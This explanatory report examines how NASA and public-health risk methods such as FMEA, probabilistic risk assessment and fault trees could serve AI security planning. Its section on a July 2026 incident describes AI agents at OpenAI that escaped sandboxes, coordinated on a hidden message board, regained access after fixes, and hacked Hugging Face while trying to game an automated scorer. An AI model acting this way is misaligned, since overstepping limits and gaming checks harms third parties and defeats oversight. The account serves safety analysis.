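# Applying risk-management methods from public health and space agencies to AI security planning

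## What does AI security planning have to deal with, and why look to other sectors?

Risk management is the organised effort to find out how an activity could cause harm and make that harm less likely or less severe until the people responsible can accept the remaining risk. Space agencies do this before launching a crew, and public health agencies do it when deciding whether a cluster of unexplained illness calls for a quarantine. Over several decades, both have developed methods for estimating risk, containing hazards, noticing failures early and preparing for emergencies. Other industries have borrowed some of these methods.

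AI security planning is much younger than risk management at public health and space agencies. It aims to protect advanced AI models from theft and abuse, and to protect people from models that take unauthorised actions. Most of this work falls to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is unclear how much the older methods can help them, partly because few people have tried applying them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature stage by stage and describes the application of established methods to frontier AI as "comparatively limited".

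### Terms

Risk has two standard definitions. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, covers only the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues prefer this narrower definition for frontier AI, and it also suits security planning. By this definition, the risk of an activity consists of the harmful outcomes it could have and how likely and severe each one is.

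A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a pathogen, a weak seal in a rocket or a model with dangerous skills. A threat is a person, group or AI agent that may cause harm through the actions it chooses, and that may adapt when the defences change. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, so that it can run code or use a website over many steps. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure, such as a firewall or a rule about who may halt an experiment, that prevents, detects or limits harm.

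Safety work deals mainly with accidents, while security work deals mainly with adversaries. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick from the record of similar valves, but past records are less reliable for predicting attacks because adversaries adapt to defenses, as a burglar does by choosing a window without a lock. Advanced AI blurs this distinction between safety and security because the same model is a hazard while it sits on a server and can become a threat once it runs as an agent.

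Transfer means using a method from one sector in another. Adoption means routinely using a method in real decisions, not just documenting it.

### The risk-management cycle

Ziosi and colleagues find much the same stages in most risk-management standards, though the details differ. Planners first decide which system, uses and surroundings to cover, and how much risk they will accept. They should set that limit at this stage, before anyone has results to defend. A typical limit in safety work is that no single failure shall cause loss of life. Planners then identify what could go wrong and which safeguards are already in place, and analyse how likely and how severe each outcome is. For this analysis, space agencies sometimes use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of a disaster from the chances of the separate failures that lead to it.

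The next step is evaluation, in which someone compares the estimate with the criterion and decides whether to go ahead. If the risk is too high, planners treat it. In ISO 31000, treatment includes passing the risk to another party or accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues exclude both from their term, "mitigation", because neither reduces the harm.

Planners monitor and report throughout this process, and return to an earlier stage when the findings call for it. Public health calls this monitoring "surveillance", meaning the continuous collection and interpretation of data to guide action. Someone also has to be responsible for each step. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (April 2025) reports that banks make one named person responsible for each type of risk, and that these people meet as a committee. The commentary found no such standard practice in AI.

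Frontier AI complicates the first stage of the cycle. A maker of infusion pumps can write down what the pump is for, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, and what it can do depends on the prompt, the tools and the software around it. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically list how people might misuse their systems.

### What a security plan covers

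A security plan for advanced AI has to cover at least four problems. The first is theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour. A thief with a copy can run the model on other machines, beyond the reach of the developer's filters and monitoring. The second is misuse, where a customer with ordinary access gets the model to help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The third is insiders, meaning staff and contractors with legitimate access, who may leak information or sabotage systems through malice, pressure or carelessness. The fourth is that a model may go beyond the task and permissions its operators gave it. These problems overlap. A model that has obtained an administrator's credentials is in much the same position as a malicious insider, and may be able to reach the weights.

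Developers' main published planning document is the safety framework, a policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. The developer picks dangerous abilities to watch, such as skill at cyberattacks, defines a threshold for each, and tests new models against these thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer must strengthen its safeguards before proceeding. AI Frontiers traces the form to voluntary "Responsible Scaling Policies" and notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published frameworks before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. An internal Safety Advisory Group oversees OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, and makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

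This arrangement depends on testing, which carries its own risks. To learn the most that a model can do, a developer may switch off some of the safeguards that would restrain it in public use. OpenAI was running such tests in July 2026.

### The July 2026 incident

That month, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, virtual computers with restricted network access. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

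| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission and leave notes for one another on an internal software server. One OpenAI team notices. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym evaluation and advise that nobody needs to stop the run. |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the server. |
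| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the server offline. By the next day it has closed the routes it knows about. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access by another route and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
| 19 July | An alert about odd activity in OpenAI's own systems leads staff to begin stopping the evaluation. |
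| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly. |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the detection that led to a shutdown. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the technical report as an account of warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. Missing a sign and failing to act on one are separate faults. Better sensors help with the first, but they would have done little on 27 June, when the sensor worked and the responders understood much of what they saw, including the improvised message board. Eight days later, the leaders who handled the outage either did not know that the board existed or did not grasp what it meant. They repaired the server and the tests continued. Even after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI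 did not immediately make the connection. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

OpenAI already had much of what it needed. It had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run the monitors on these evaluations. It also had production safeguards. In a test after the event, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold under the standard ChatGPT set-up. The company has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security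 team more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate with hindsight.

An outside investigation covered a different part of the story. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They looked for a way to fool the automated scorer instead, and went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. Of 533 agents that had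 been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% still quickly took part. OpenAI found others that refused.

Harm to Hugging Face was a by-product of trying to pass a test, so a developer looking only for malicious intent would have found little. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. As a group, the agents also reached milestones that the investigators thought even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. A developer that assesses agents one at a time will therefore underrate what they can do together.

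The investigation was narrow. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, and almost all the data came from 7 July onwards. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they flag it. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. Most importantly, the agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended and how the company responded. The organisational timeline, from the team that noticed in May to the decision of 27 June, therefore relies on OpenAI's own account.

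On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, and he wants a judge to order changes and make it give up related profits, according to Boone's (2026) Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint states that OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents are not confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

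### Why public health and space agencies, and where the likeness fails

The first reason to borrow from public health and space agencies is that disasters are rare, which makes their risk hard to estimate from past events. NASA flew the space shuttle 135 times and lost two crews, far too few losses to determine the risk of the next flight from the loss rate alone. Frontier AI developers have even less data, because some of the outcomes they want to prevent have never happened.

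Data on the smaller failures are also poor. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. That count and California's figure of 80 measure different things, and neither comes with the number of runs without an incident, so neither can be used to calculate a rate. Health officials have a similar problem at the start of an outbreak, when they have to act knowing the number of reported cases but not the number of infections.

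AI security planning also has to deal with complexity. The Hugging Face attack had several causes. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. The other causes were a very persistent model, a server that separate runs shared, and the absence of monitoring. Aerospace engineers have long experience of accidents in which several weaknesses, each tolerable alone, combine.

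Sources disagree about which sectors to learn from. AI Frontiers recommends finance, cybersecurity, enterprise and environmental risk management, and advises against industries where technology changes slowly, such as nuclear power. New AI models arrive every few months and can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. This is a serious objection to methods that need a long failure record for stable parts, but a much weaker one to a rule about who may stop a test, because that rule still applies when the model changes.

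The harder problem is that agents adapt. OpenAI closed the known routes by 6 July, and agents in new runs had found another by 8 July. Rocket parts, such as seals, do not adapt to repairs. Public health is a somewhat closer comparison because pathogens evolve to evade drugs and vaccines, but they cannot read the published description of a test in order to beat it, as some of these agents did. Human thieves and spies also adapt, and they can wait before acting.

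Frontier developers also face commercial competition that government agencies do not. Space agencies work under political and schedule pressure, but they do not lose customers to a rival during a delay. After the incident, OpenAI paused part of its training and held back its largest planned run, at what it called significant cost to its research. In a statement reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That allegation is unproven, but even if it is false, developers have an incentive to keep going, because investigating a warning takes time and nothing obliges their competitors to wait.

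## How do space agencies analyse and calculate risk?

Because NASA has had so few losses to learn from, its engineers estimate the risk of a flight by studying how the vehicle's parts could fail. Their two main methods are failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists possible failures and what each would cause, and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how likely they are. NASA also has rules on how managers should use the results and who may accept a risk.

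### Failure modes and effects analysis

An FMEA starts from a list of parts. For each part, analysts write down every way it could fail. A valve, for example, could stick open, stick shut or leak. They then trace what each failure would do to the neighbouring parts and to the whole system (Dillon, Klein et al., 2019, *Valuing Rigor in the Risk Management Process*). Most analysts also score how critical each part is. A common score, the Risk Priority Number, is usually the product of ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

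NASA classified space shuttle parts by the worst result of a failure, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes the classes. Criticality 1 meant a threat to the crew's lives or the vehicle's survival, Criticality 2 meant a threat to the mission, and Criticality 3 covered anything less. The letter R marked an item with a backup, so a valve in class 1R endangered the crew only if its backup failed too.

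Each shuttle contractor carried out the FMEA for the parts it built. An item went on a critical items list if it did not meet NASA's design, reliability and safety requirements and its failure could cause the loss of the crew, the vehicle or the mission. NASA first used the analysis as a design tool, and later also used it in operations to decide where to inspect and to spot trends in failures.

An FMEA identifies which failures would be fatal, but not which are likely. Two items can both be rated Criticality 1 even if one is a thousand times more likely to fail. In January 1988, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that NASA's shuttle analyses did not address the relative probabilities of dangerous conditions. Dillon and colleagues think an FMEA may be enough when the most critical items are also the largest contributors to risk, but checking whether they are requires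 estimating the probabilities.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) can miss an accident that requires two minor failures together, because analysts consider one failure at a time. The shuttle FMEAs covered each major element, such as the external tank or the boosters, separately. NASA also studied the interfaces between elements, and it searched once, in 1978, for multiple and cascading failures. But the committee found that NASA based all engineering waivers solely on the FMEA, including those that let certain high-risk design features remain.

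### Event trees and fault trees

A PRA addresses both gaps. Analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. A NASA (2004) directive, since cancelled, set out the steps in order: define the objective, study the system, identify the initiating events, model the scenarios that could follow, and then model the failures behind those scenarios.

An initiating event is a failure or outside shock that could start an accident. Suppose a spacecraft's fuel line has a 1% chance of leaking during a mission. A sensor should detect the leak and a valve should then cut off the fuel, but the sensor misses 5% of leaks and the valve fails to close 2% of the time. An event tree starts with the leak and branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works or fails.

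| Sensor | Valve | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the leak | Closes | Mission continues | 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.00931 |
| Detects the leak | Stays open | Loss of vehicle | 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.00019 |
| Misses the leak | Receives no command | Loss of vehicle | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00050 |

The chance of losing the vehicle to a leak is 0.00019 + 0.00050 = 0.00069, or about 1 in 1,450. Missed leaks account for nearly three quarters of it, so improving the sensor would reduce the risk more than improving the valve.

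Analysts use a fault tree to find numbers such as the valve's 2%. They put the unwanted event at the top and work backwards through its causes, which they connect with logical gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur. If the causes are independent, the probability is their product:

P(all occur) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An OR gate means that any one cause is enough. The probability is 1 minus the chance that none of them occurs:

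P(at least one occurs) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose the valve stays open if it jams, which has probability 0.01, or if it loses power. It loses power only if the main and backup supplies both fail, each with probability 0.1. The AND rule gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for a loss of power. The OR rule then gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199, or about 2%, for the valve staying open. Adding the two probabilities would give 0.02, which is slightly too high because it counts twice the case in which the valve jams and also loses power. The difference hardly matters when probabilities are small, and analysts often just add them.

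### Finding the largest contributors

Siriwardana's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a training course from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, tells analysts to keep breaking failures down until they reach parts for which they have data. Software then searches the resulting fault tree for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that would bring down the system. One exercise describes a system with a tank, a pump, two check valves and two parallel lines, each with two ordinary valves that each fail with probability 0.001. Because the system needs only one working line, the ordinary valves cause a system failure only if at least one fails on each line.

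| What fails | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0.00001 | 62% |
| One valve on each line (four possible pairs) | 0.000004 | 25% |
| Either check valve | 0.000002 | 12% |
| Tank | 0.0000001 | 0.6% |
| Total | 0.0000161 | |

The pump has no backup, so it contributes more than twice as much risk as all the ordinary valves together, even though each of those valves is a hundred times more likely to fail. An FMEA would flag the pump as a single point of failure, but it would flag the tank in the same way.

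Analysts use several measures to rank parts. The Fussell-Vesely measure is the share of total risk that involves a given part. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which total risk would rise if the part were certain to fail. This factor is about 62,000 for both the tank and the pump, since the system cannot work without either, and about 125 for a single ordinary valve. An engineer who wants to reduce risk should start with the pump, but the tank's high factor means it still needs protection from anything that would make it less reliable.

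### Common-cause failure

The AND rule works only if the failures are independent. Backups often have the same design, location or maintenance crew as the part they back up, so one cause can disable both. In January 1986, hot gas burned through both the primary and secondary O-ring seals in a booster joint on the shuttle Challenger, and seven astronauts died.

Even a small amount of sharing changes the result. Take two safeguards that each fail with probability 0.01. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail becomes:

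0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

That is about 1 in 900, or some eleven times higher. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show why adding copies of the same safeguard may achieve little. A third identical safeguard would reduce the risk to 1 in a million if all three failed independently, but if the shared cause disables all three, the risk stays at about 1 in 1,000. With only the original two safeguards, halving the fraction of failures that have a shared cause would reduce the risk to about 1 in 1,700, so it is better to make the second safeguard different than to add a third identical one.

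The same is true of Siriwardana's exercise. If a tenth of valve failures affected one valve on each line at once, these shared failures would add 0.0001 to the total risk, about six times the risk from everything else in the system.

NASA's analysts use a more general version of this calculation with "alpha factors". An alpha factor is the fraction of failure events in which a given number of similar components fail together. For three similar components in a system that fails if any two of them do, Siriwardana gives the probability of system failure as:

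3Q₁² + 3Q₂ + Q₃

Q₁ is the chance that a particular component fails, Q₂ is the chance that a particular pair fails from a shared cause, and Q₃ is the chance that all three components fail from a shared cause. These terms cover causes that the fault tree leaves out, such as a technician making the same mistake on every unit. If two parts visibly depend on the same power supply, analysts should put that supply in the tree instead.

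Alpha factors may matter more than any other figure to the safety of a redundant system on a rocket. NASA has too little failure history of its own to calculate them, so it takes them from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's records on power plants.

### How uncertain the answer is

A total such as 0.0000161 looks more exact than it is, because analysts have to estimate each input. Siriwardana's course teaches them to give every failure probability a range, with a width that depends on where the data came from. They express this width as an error factor, the ratio of the top of the range (the 95th percentile) to its middle (the median).

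| Source of the failure data | Error factor |
|---|---|
| Same component on another launch vehicle | 3 |
| Same component elsewhere in aerospace | 5 |
| Same component in another industry | 6 |
| Prediction from a military handbook, same component | 8 |
| Non-expert engineering judgement, documented process | 10 |
| Non-expert engineering judgement, undocumented process | 15 |

If the data cover a similar component instead of the same one, the error factor rises by one. With an error factor of 3, a component's probability of failure could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the median estimate to three times that estimate, a ninefold range. With an error factor of 15, the range is 225-fold.

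Agencies combine the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation, in which software picks a random value from each input's range, calculates the result and repeats this several thousand times. The mean of the results is the best estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain that estimate is.

Parts that share a data source need special care, because an error in the data affects them all. Suppose analysts think that a type of valve has a failure probability of either 0.001 or 0.019, with equal odds. If one valve has the higher probability, so does the other, so the probability that two such valves both fail is the average of the two squared probabilities, or about 0.00018. Squaring the average probability of 0.01 would give only 0.0001. Uncertainty about a part's failure probability therefore raises the estimated risk for a system that fails only when two such parts both fail, even if their failures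 are otherwise independent.

### From analysis to decision

NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) contains its current rules and is due to expire in April 2027. A new risk management handbook (NASA, 2024) replaces the 2011 edition. NASA defines risk as the potential to fall short of stated objectives, which can mean a late or over-budget project as well as the death of a crew. Its risk management process has two parts.

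Managers use risk-informed decision making to choose among options, such as rival designs. They set objectives and ways to measure them, list the alternatives, analyse the risk of each and deliberate before choosing. They deliberate because the models leave things out, including some of what the organisation knows from experience. PRA teams generally present the relative risks without recommending an option, according to Siriwardana, since a riskier design may have benefits that justify it.

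Continuous risk management begins once managers have chosen an option. The performance they expected from it becomes the baseline, and staff look for anything that could cause a shortfall. They then follow the usual cycle of analysis, treatment and monitoring. NASA gives the example of a science module that should weigh 50 kg. The team and its managers could agree in advance how likely the module must be to exceed 50 kg before the team has to refer the decision to them.

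The manager must accept, mitigate, close, research or watch each risk, and each choice carries a duty. For example, a manager who mitigates a risk must name the measurements that will show whether the mitigation works, and one who watches a risk must set a trigger or date for reviewing it. If none of these responses is possible, the manager passes the decision up a level.

In January 2023, NASA announced the cancellation of its 2004 PRA directive as a step towards policy based more on objectives. PRA itself remains in use, and the Marshall course includes material from 2025.

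### The risk matrix

Managers often report risks to one another using a matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity of consequence on the other. The cells usually range in colour from green to red. NASA allows matrices as a reporting format, provided that the units using them agree on what the categories mean.

A matrix is quick to read, but it discards information. One cell might cover risks with a likelihood of 1% to 10% and a loss of $1 million to $10 million. A 1.1% chance of losing $1.1 million (an expected loss of about $12,000) and a 9% chance of losing $9 million (an expected loss of $810,000) would both fall in that cell. The matrix would rate them equally, although the second expected loss is about 67 times the first. A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. An 11% chance of losing $1.1 million would rank above the 9% chance of losing $9 million because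 it falls in the next likelihood category up, although its expected loss is only $121,000.

Verbal categories introduce another error because people read them differently. Dillon and colleagues cite 1951 interviews in which Sherman Kent, working with the CIA, asked members of the US Board of National Estimates what they meant by a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Defining each category numerically solves this problem, but detail within each cell is still lost.

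A risk matrix also does not show the total risk. By the OR rule, ten independent risks with a 1% chance each produce a 9.6% chance that at least one will occur, even if all ten are in green cells. NASA recognises this problem and asks for an estimate of aggregate risk where feasible. Some decisions about crewed vehicles require the probability of losing the crew from any cause.

Even a good estimate of aggregate risk includes only the risks that someone wrote down. Dillon and colleagues counted the risks recorded over two years by the teams of seven Goddard projects of the same class and phase, and the counts ranged from 2 to 121. Some projects are more dangerous than others, but a gap this wide suggests that some teams looked much harder for risks. A nearly empty risk matrix may therefore mean either that the project is safe or that nobody looked hard for risks.

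### Deliberate attacks

NASA applies the same process to sabotage and hacking as to accidental failures. A revision in April 2022 made cybersecurity an explicit part of the rules. Because the frequency of attacks is hard to estimate, NASA recommends estimating the chance of harm if a particular type of attacker is present (a conditional likelihood). It allows separate matrices for these estimates.

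Conditional likelihoods make it possible to compare defences without predicting the attacker's plans. A conditional likelihood of 0.5 means that a given attack, if attempted, would succeed half the time. It does not include the chance that the attack will be attempted, so analysts cannot simply add it to the probability that a valve will stick. If managers want a combined index, NASA lets analysts replace the missing attack frequency with a weight based on expert judgement and intelligence reports. The index then depends heavily on those judgements.

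### Who may accept a risk

NASA holds one named person, rather than a committee, responsible for each decision to accept a risk. For a project, this is normally the project manager, who must act within limits set by more senior officials. The Administrator, who heads the agency, decides how much risk NASA is prepared to take in human spaceflight (its "risk posture"). NASA's *Updated Handbook Takes a Comprehensive and Integrated Approach to Risk Management* (2025) lists defining these leadership roles among the new handbook's main purposes.

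The manager cannot accept a safety risk alone. Technical Authorities, the officials responsible for safety, engineering and health, must agree that the technical case is sound, that the manager has the authority to accept the risk and that the risk is acceptable. If one of them disagrees, the decision goes up a level through a formal dissent process. If they agree, the manager must still report the decision one level up, so that someone can see how accepted risks accumulate.

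When astronauts or pilots are at risk, their official spokesperson and their supervisors must also formally consent for them. The Administrator gives consent for the general public.

The manager has to record the reasons for accepting the risk, the assumptions behind the decision and when someone will review those assumptions. For safety risks, the reasons must include that NASA has already done everything practical to reduce them. NASA also treats decisions such as cancelling a planned flight test or relaxing a cybersecurity requirement as risk acceptance, even if nobody describes them that way, and requires the same signatures. Without this rule, a project under schedule pressure could take on a great deal of risk through small changes that no one had formally approved.

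### What these methods need in order to work

The calculations depend on data about components, which analysts can take from flight records, tests or other industries and adjust to the failure in question. For example, Siriwardana's course gives a filter an overall failure rate of 0.00001 and attributes 4% of failures to rupture, so the rate of rupture is 0.0000004. For structural parts, analysts can use the range of loads a part may face and the range of its possible strength to calculate the chance that load exceeds strength. This works even if no such part has ever broken, because analysts understand the physics.

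Sometimes engineers cannot get a usable probability from either records or physics. NASA's ICESat-2 satellite carried an instrument with two lasers, one of them a spare. According to Dillon and colleagues, one laser failed late in development and the team feared the other would too. The laser was unique, so there was no substantial failure record they could use to calculate the odds. The team assumed that a second failure was likely enough, given the consequences, to justify paying for a replacement, and bought one. That may well have been the right choice, but they did not reach it through PRA.

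PRA also takes time and money, so NASA usually reserves it for large, prominent projects. Dillon and colleagues asked ten Goddard project managers to rate the importance of 13 sources of information about risk on a five-point scale. PRA came last, with an average of 2.7, while trade studies, which compare technical options, came first with 4.3. Ten managers are too few for a firm conclusion, as the researchers acknowledge. The low score is consistent with the fact that many serious risks can be found without complex analysis.

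The researchers used a cost model to estimate when deeper risk analysis saves money. In their invented project, a basic risk process costs $15,000, and an aggressive one costs $100,000 but is better at catching a flaw early. If there is a 10% chance that the flaw exists, the aggressive process saves an average of $61,000 compared with the basic one, but at 5% it loses $12,000. The break-even point is just under 6%, though it would shift with different assumptions about the cost of failure or the chance of detection.

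Analysts also need a reasonably stable design, because a fault tree describes a specific arrangement of parts. Siriwardana's course has them start with a rough model, refine it at each major design review, and update it after later changes. NASA sometimes went years without updating the hazard analyses for important, high-risk shuttle subsystems, even though the design had changed or dangerous failures had occurred.

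Finally, analysts must be able to identify the ways a system can fail. Failures caused by interactions between parts are the hardest to identify, because a model that includes every possible interaction quickly becomes too complex to check. Dillon and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security assessment of biological terrorism as a warning. The National Academy of Sciences criticised the assessment for being too complex to validate and for needing far more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of the subject could support.

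Software poses a similar difficulty, which also affects any attempt to use PRA for AI. Siriwardana's course treats a software fault that could end the mission as a single point of failure and spreads the estimated risk across the lines of code, rather than breaking software down in a fault tree. According to the course, most software failures happen when a system enters conditions that its designers did not anticipate or understood poorly, and analysts cannot put a failure in the tree if they have not thought of it.

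## Why did NASA reject numerical risk assessment, and what brought it back?

NASA adopted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) late and under pressure. American aerospace and missile programmes developed some of the first methods for calculating risk in the early 1960s, and NASA tried them on the Apollo programme. It then avoided them for most of two decades, until it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to NASA's 2002 guide to PRA, the nuclear industry adopted the method in the meantime, largely because it had to defend its survival.

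### The Apollo estimate

Haggai Cohen, NASA's deputy chief engineer during Apollo, told IEEE Spectrum that the agency had hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely. The calculated chance was below 5%. By Cohen's account, the NASA Administrator feared that publishing the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and disbanded the effort, and NASA deliberately avoided such calculations afterwards.

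This account rests on memory. The magazine published it in 1989, some two decades after the events, and cited no document. Will Willoughby, Apollo's head of reliability and safety, backed Cohen up in the same article, but NASA's 2002 guide introduces the story with "Legend has it". Jones repeats the 5% figure in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, but takes it from the magazine. He also quotes, from a different source, an Apollo-era estimate that NASA would lose 30 astronauts before it brought three home. With three to a crew, that is one success in 11 attempts, so bleak forecasts do seem to have circulated at the time.

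Accounts of NASA's motive differ. Cohen blamed fear of publicity, whereas NASA (2018) explained in a set of slides that people believed the estimated risk was too high. They may well have been right. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) explains that Apollo's analysts allowed for uncertainty by entering a pessimistic failure rate for each subsystem. This pessimism compounds across subsystems. If 30 subsystems must all work and each has a 99% chance of doing so, the mission has a 0.99³⁰ = 74% chance of success. If a cautious analyst enters 90% for each subsystem instead, the estimate falls to 0.9³⁰ = 4%.

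NASA went on to land six crews on the moon and bring them all home, which would have been very unlikely if each attempt had only a 5% chance of success. But the spacecraft that flew differed somewhat from the ones the analysts had assessed. After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, NASA reduced the flammable material in the capsule, changed its atmosphere and let working engineers challenge a design at any time. Jones, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, credits this alarm about risk for Apollo's success. If he is right, the estimates proved too pessimistic partly because engineers took them seriously and reduced the risk. Willoughby concluded instead that careful design had made statistics unnecessary, and many of his colleagues took that view with them to the space shuttle program.

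### A shortage of data

For the shuttle, NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and engineering judgement. Its Johnson Space Center defended this choice in a 1985 safety analysis quoted by IEEE Spectrum, arguing that verifying reliability figures would take an impractical amount of testing and that standard failure rates were too pessimistic for hardware built to the requirements of crewed flight.

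The point about testing has some merit. If a system has run n times without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing by tests alone that a rocket fails less than once in 100,000 flights would therefore take about 300,000 flights without a failure.

But the policy perpetuated itself, because managers who did not plan to calculate reliability did not ask engineers to record the data they would need. For example, NASA kept no running-time indicators on shuttle components. George Rodney, its head of safety in 1989, said that such data were easy to get but expensive and a bookkeeping burden. His deputy, James Ehl, explained that NASA certified a component and then stopped taking data, so 28 flights had yielded perhaps three or four flights' worth of tests. When NASA later wanted numerical estimates, it lacked much of the data for them. After Challenger,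 the presidential commission kept asking witnesses why nobody had systematically compared damage to the booster seals with the temperature at launch.

NASA could have escaped this trap earlier. Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out that a short flight record is a reason to use PRA, because analysts can divide a new system into parts that have longer records. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, found another flaw in the argument. He noted in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that an enormous number of tests is necessary only if failures really are that rare. If the true rate is nearer 1 in 100, faults and near misses will turn up within a modest number of flights, as they had on the shuttle. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis showing that the near misses before Challenger could have pointed to a much higher risk than NASA's official figures.

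Professional habit also worked against PRA. Engineers traditionally handle reliability with safety factors, such as building a beam to carry twice its expected load. This makes failure less likely, but the same factor of two can leave different systems with quite different probabilities of failure, so managers cannot use it to decide which system to improve first. Paté-Cornell told IEEE Spectrum that NASA's engineers might take PRA as an insult to their designs. Rodney said that for every strong advocate of PRA at NASA he could find ten people who thought it oversold.

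### The shuttle estimates

NASA had political reasons to believe the shuttle was safe. Apollo had firm support and ample money, but the White House and Congress doubted the shuttle, and NASA promised them a cheap, routine vehicle. In 1969, a NASA task group wrote that the safety of commercial jets was a desirable standard for the shuttle. When the shuttle first flew in 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director of launch vehicles, told IEEE Spectrum that some people had based their risk assessments on what seemed acceptable, without checking.

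The government required numbers anyway because of Galileo, a plutonium-powered probe bound for Jupiter. A presidential directive called for a White House safety review before any launch of nuclear material, and the review panel needed to know how likely an accident was to scatter the plutonium. The table shows four of the resulting estimates, as IEEE Spectrum reports them. The last column gives the chance of at least one such failure in 25 flights, which is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ if each flight carries the same independent risk p.

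| Analyst | Event | Estimated risk | Chance in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1979–82 | Loss of shuttle and payload during launch | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% to 0.25% |
| Teledyne, 1983 | Booster failure | About 1 in 100 | 22%, or 40% if the rate is per booster |
| Johnson Space Center, 1985 | Fracture of a booster's case or joints | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Planning Research Corp., 1988 | Loss of shuttle between launch and release of payload | 1 in 78 | 28% |

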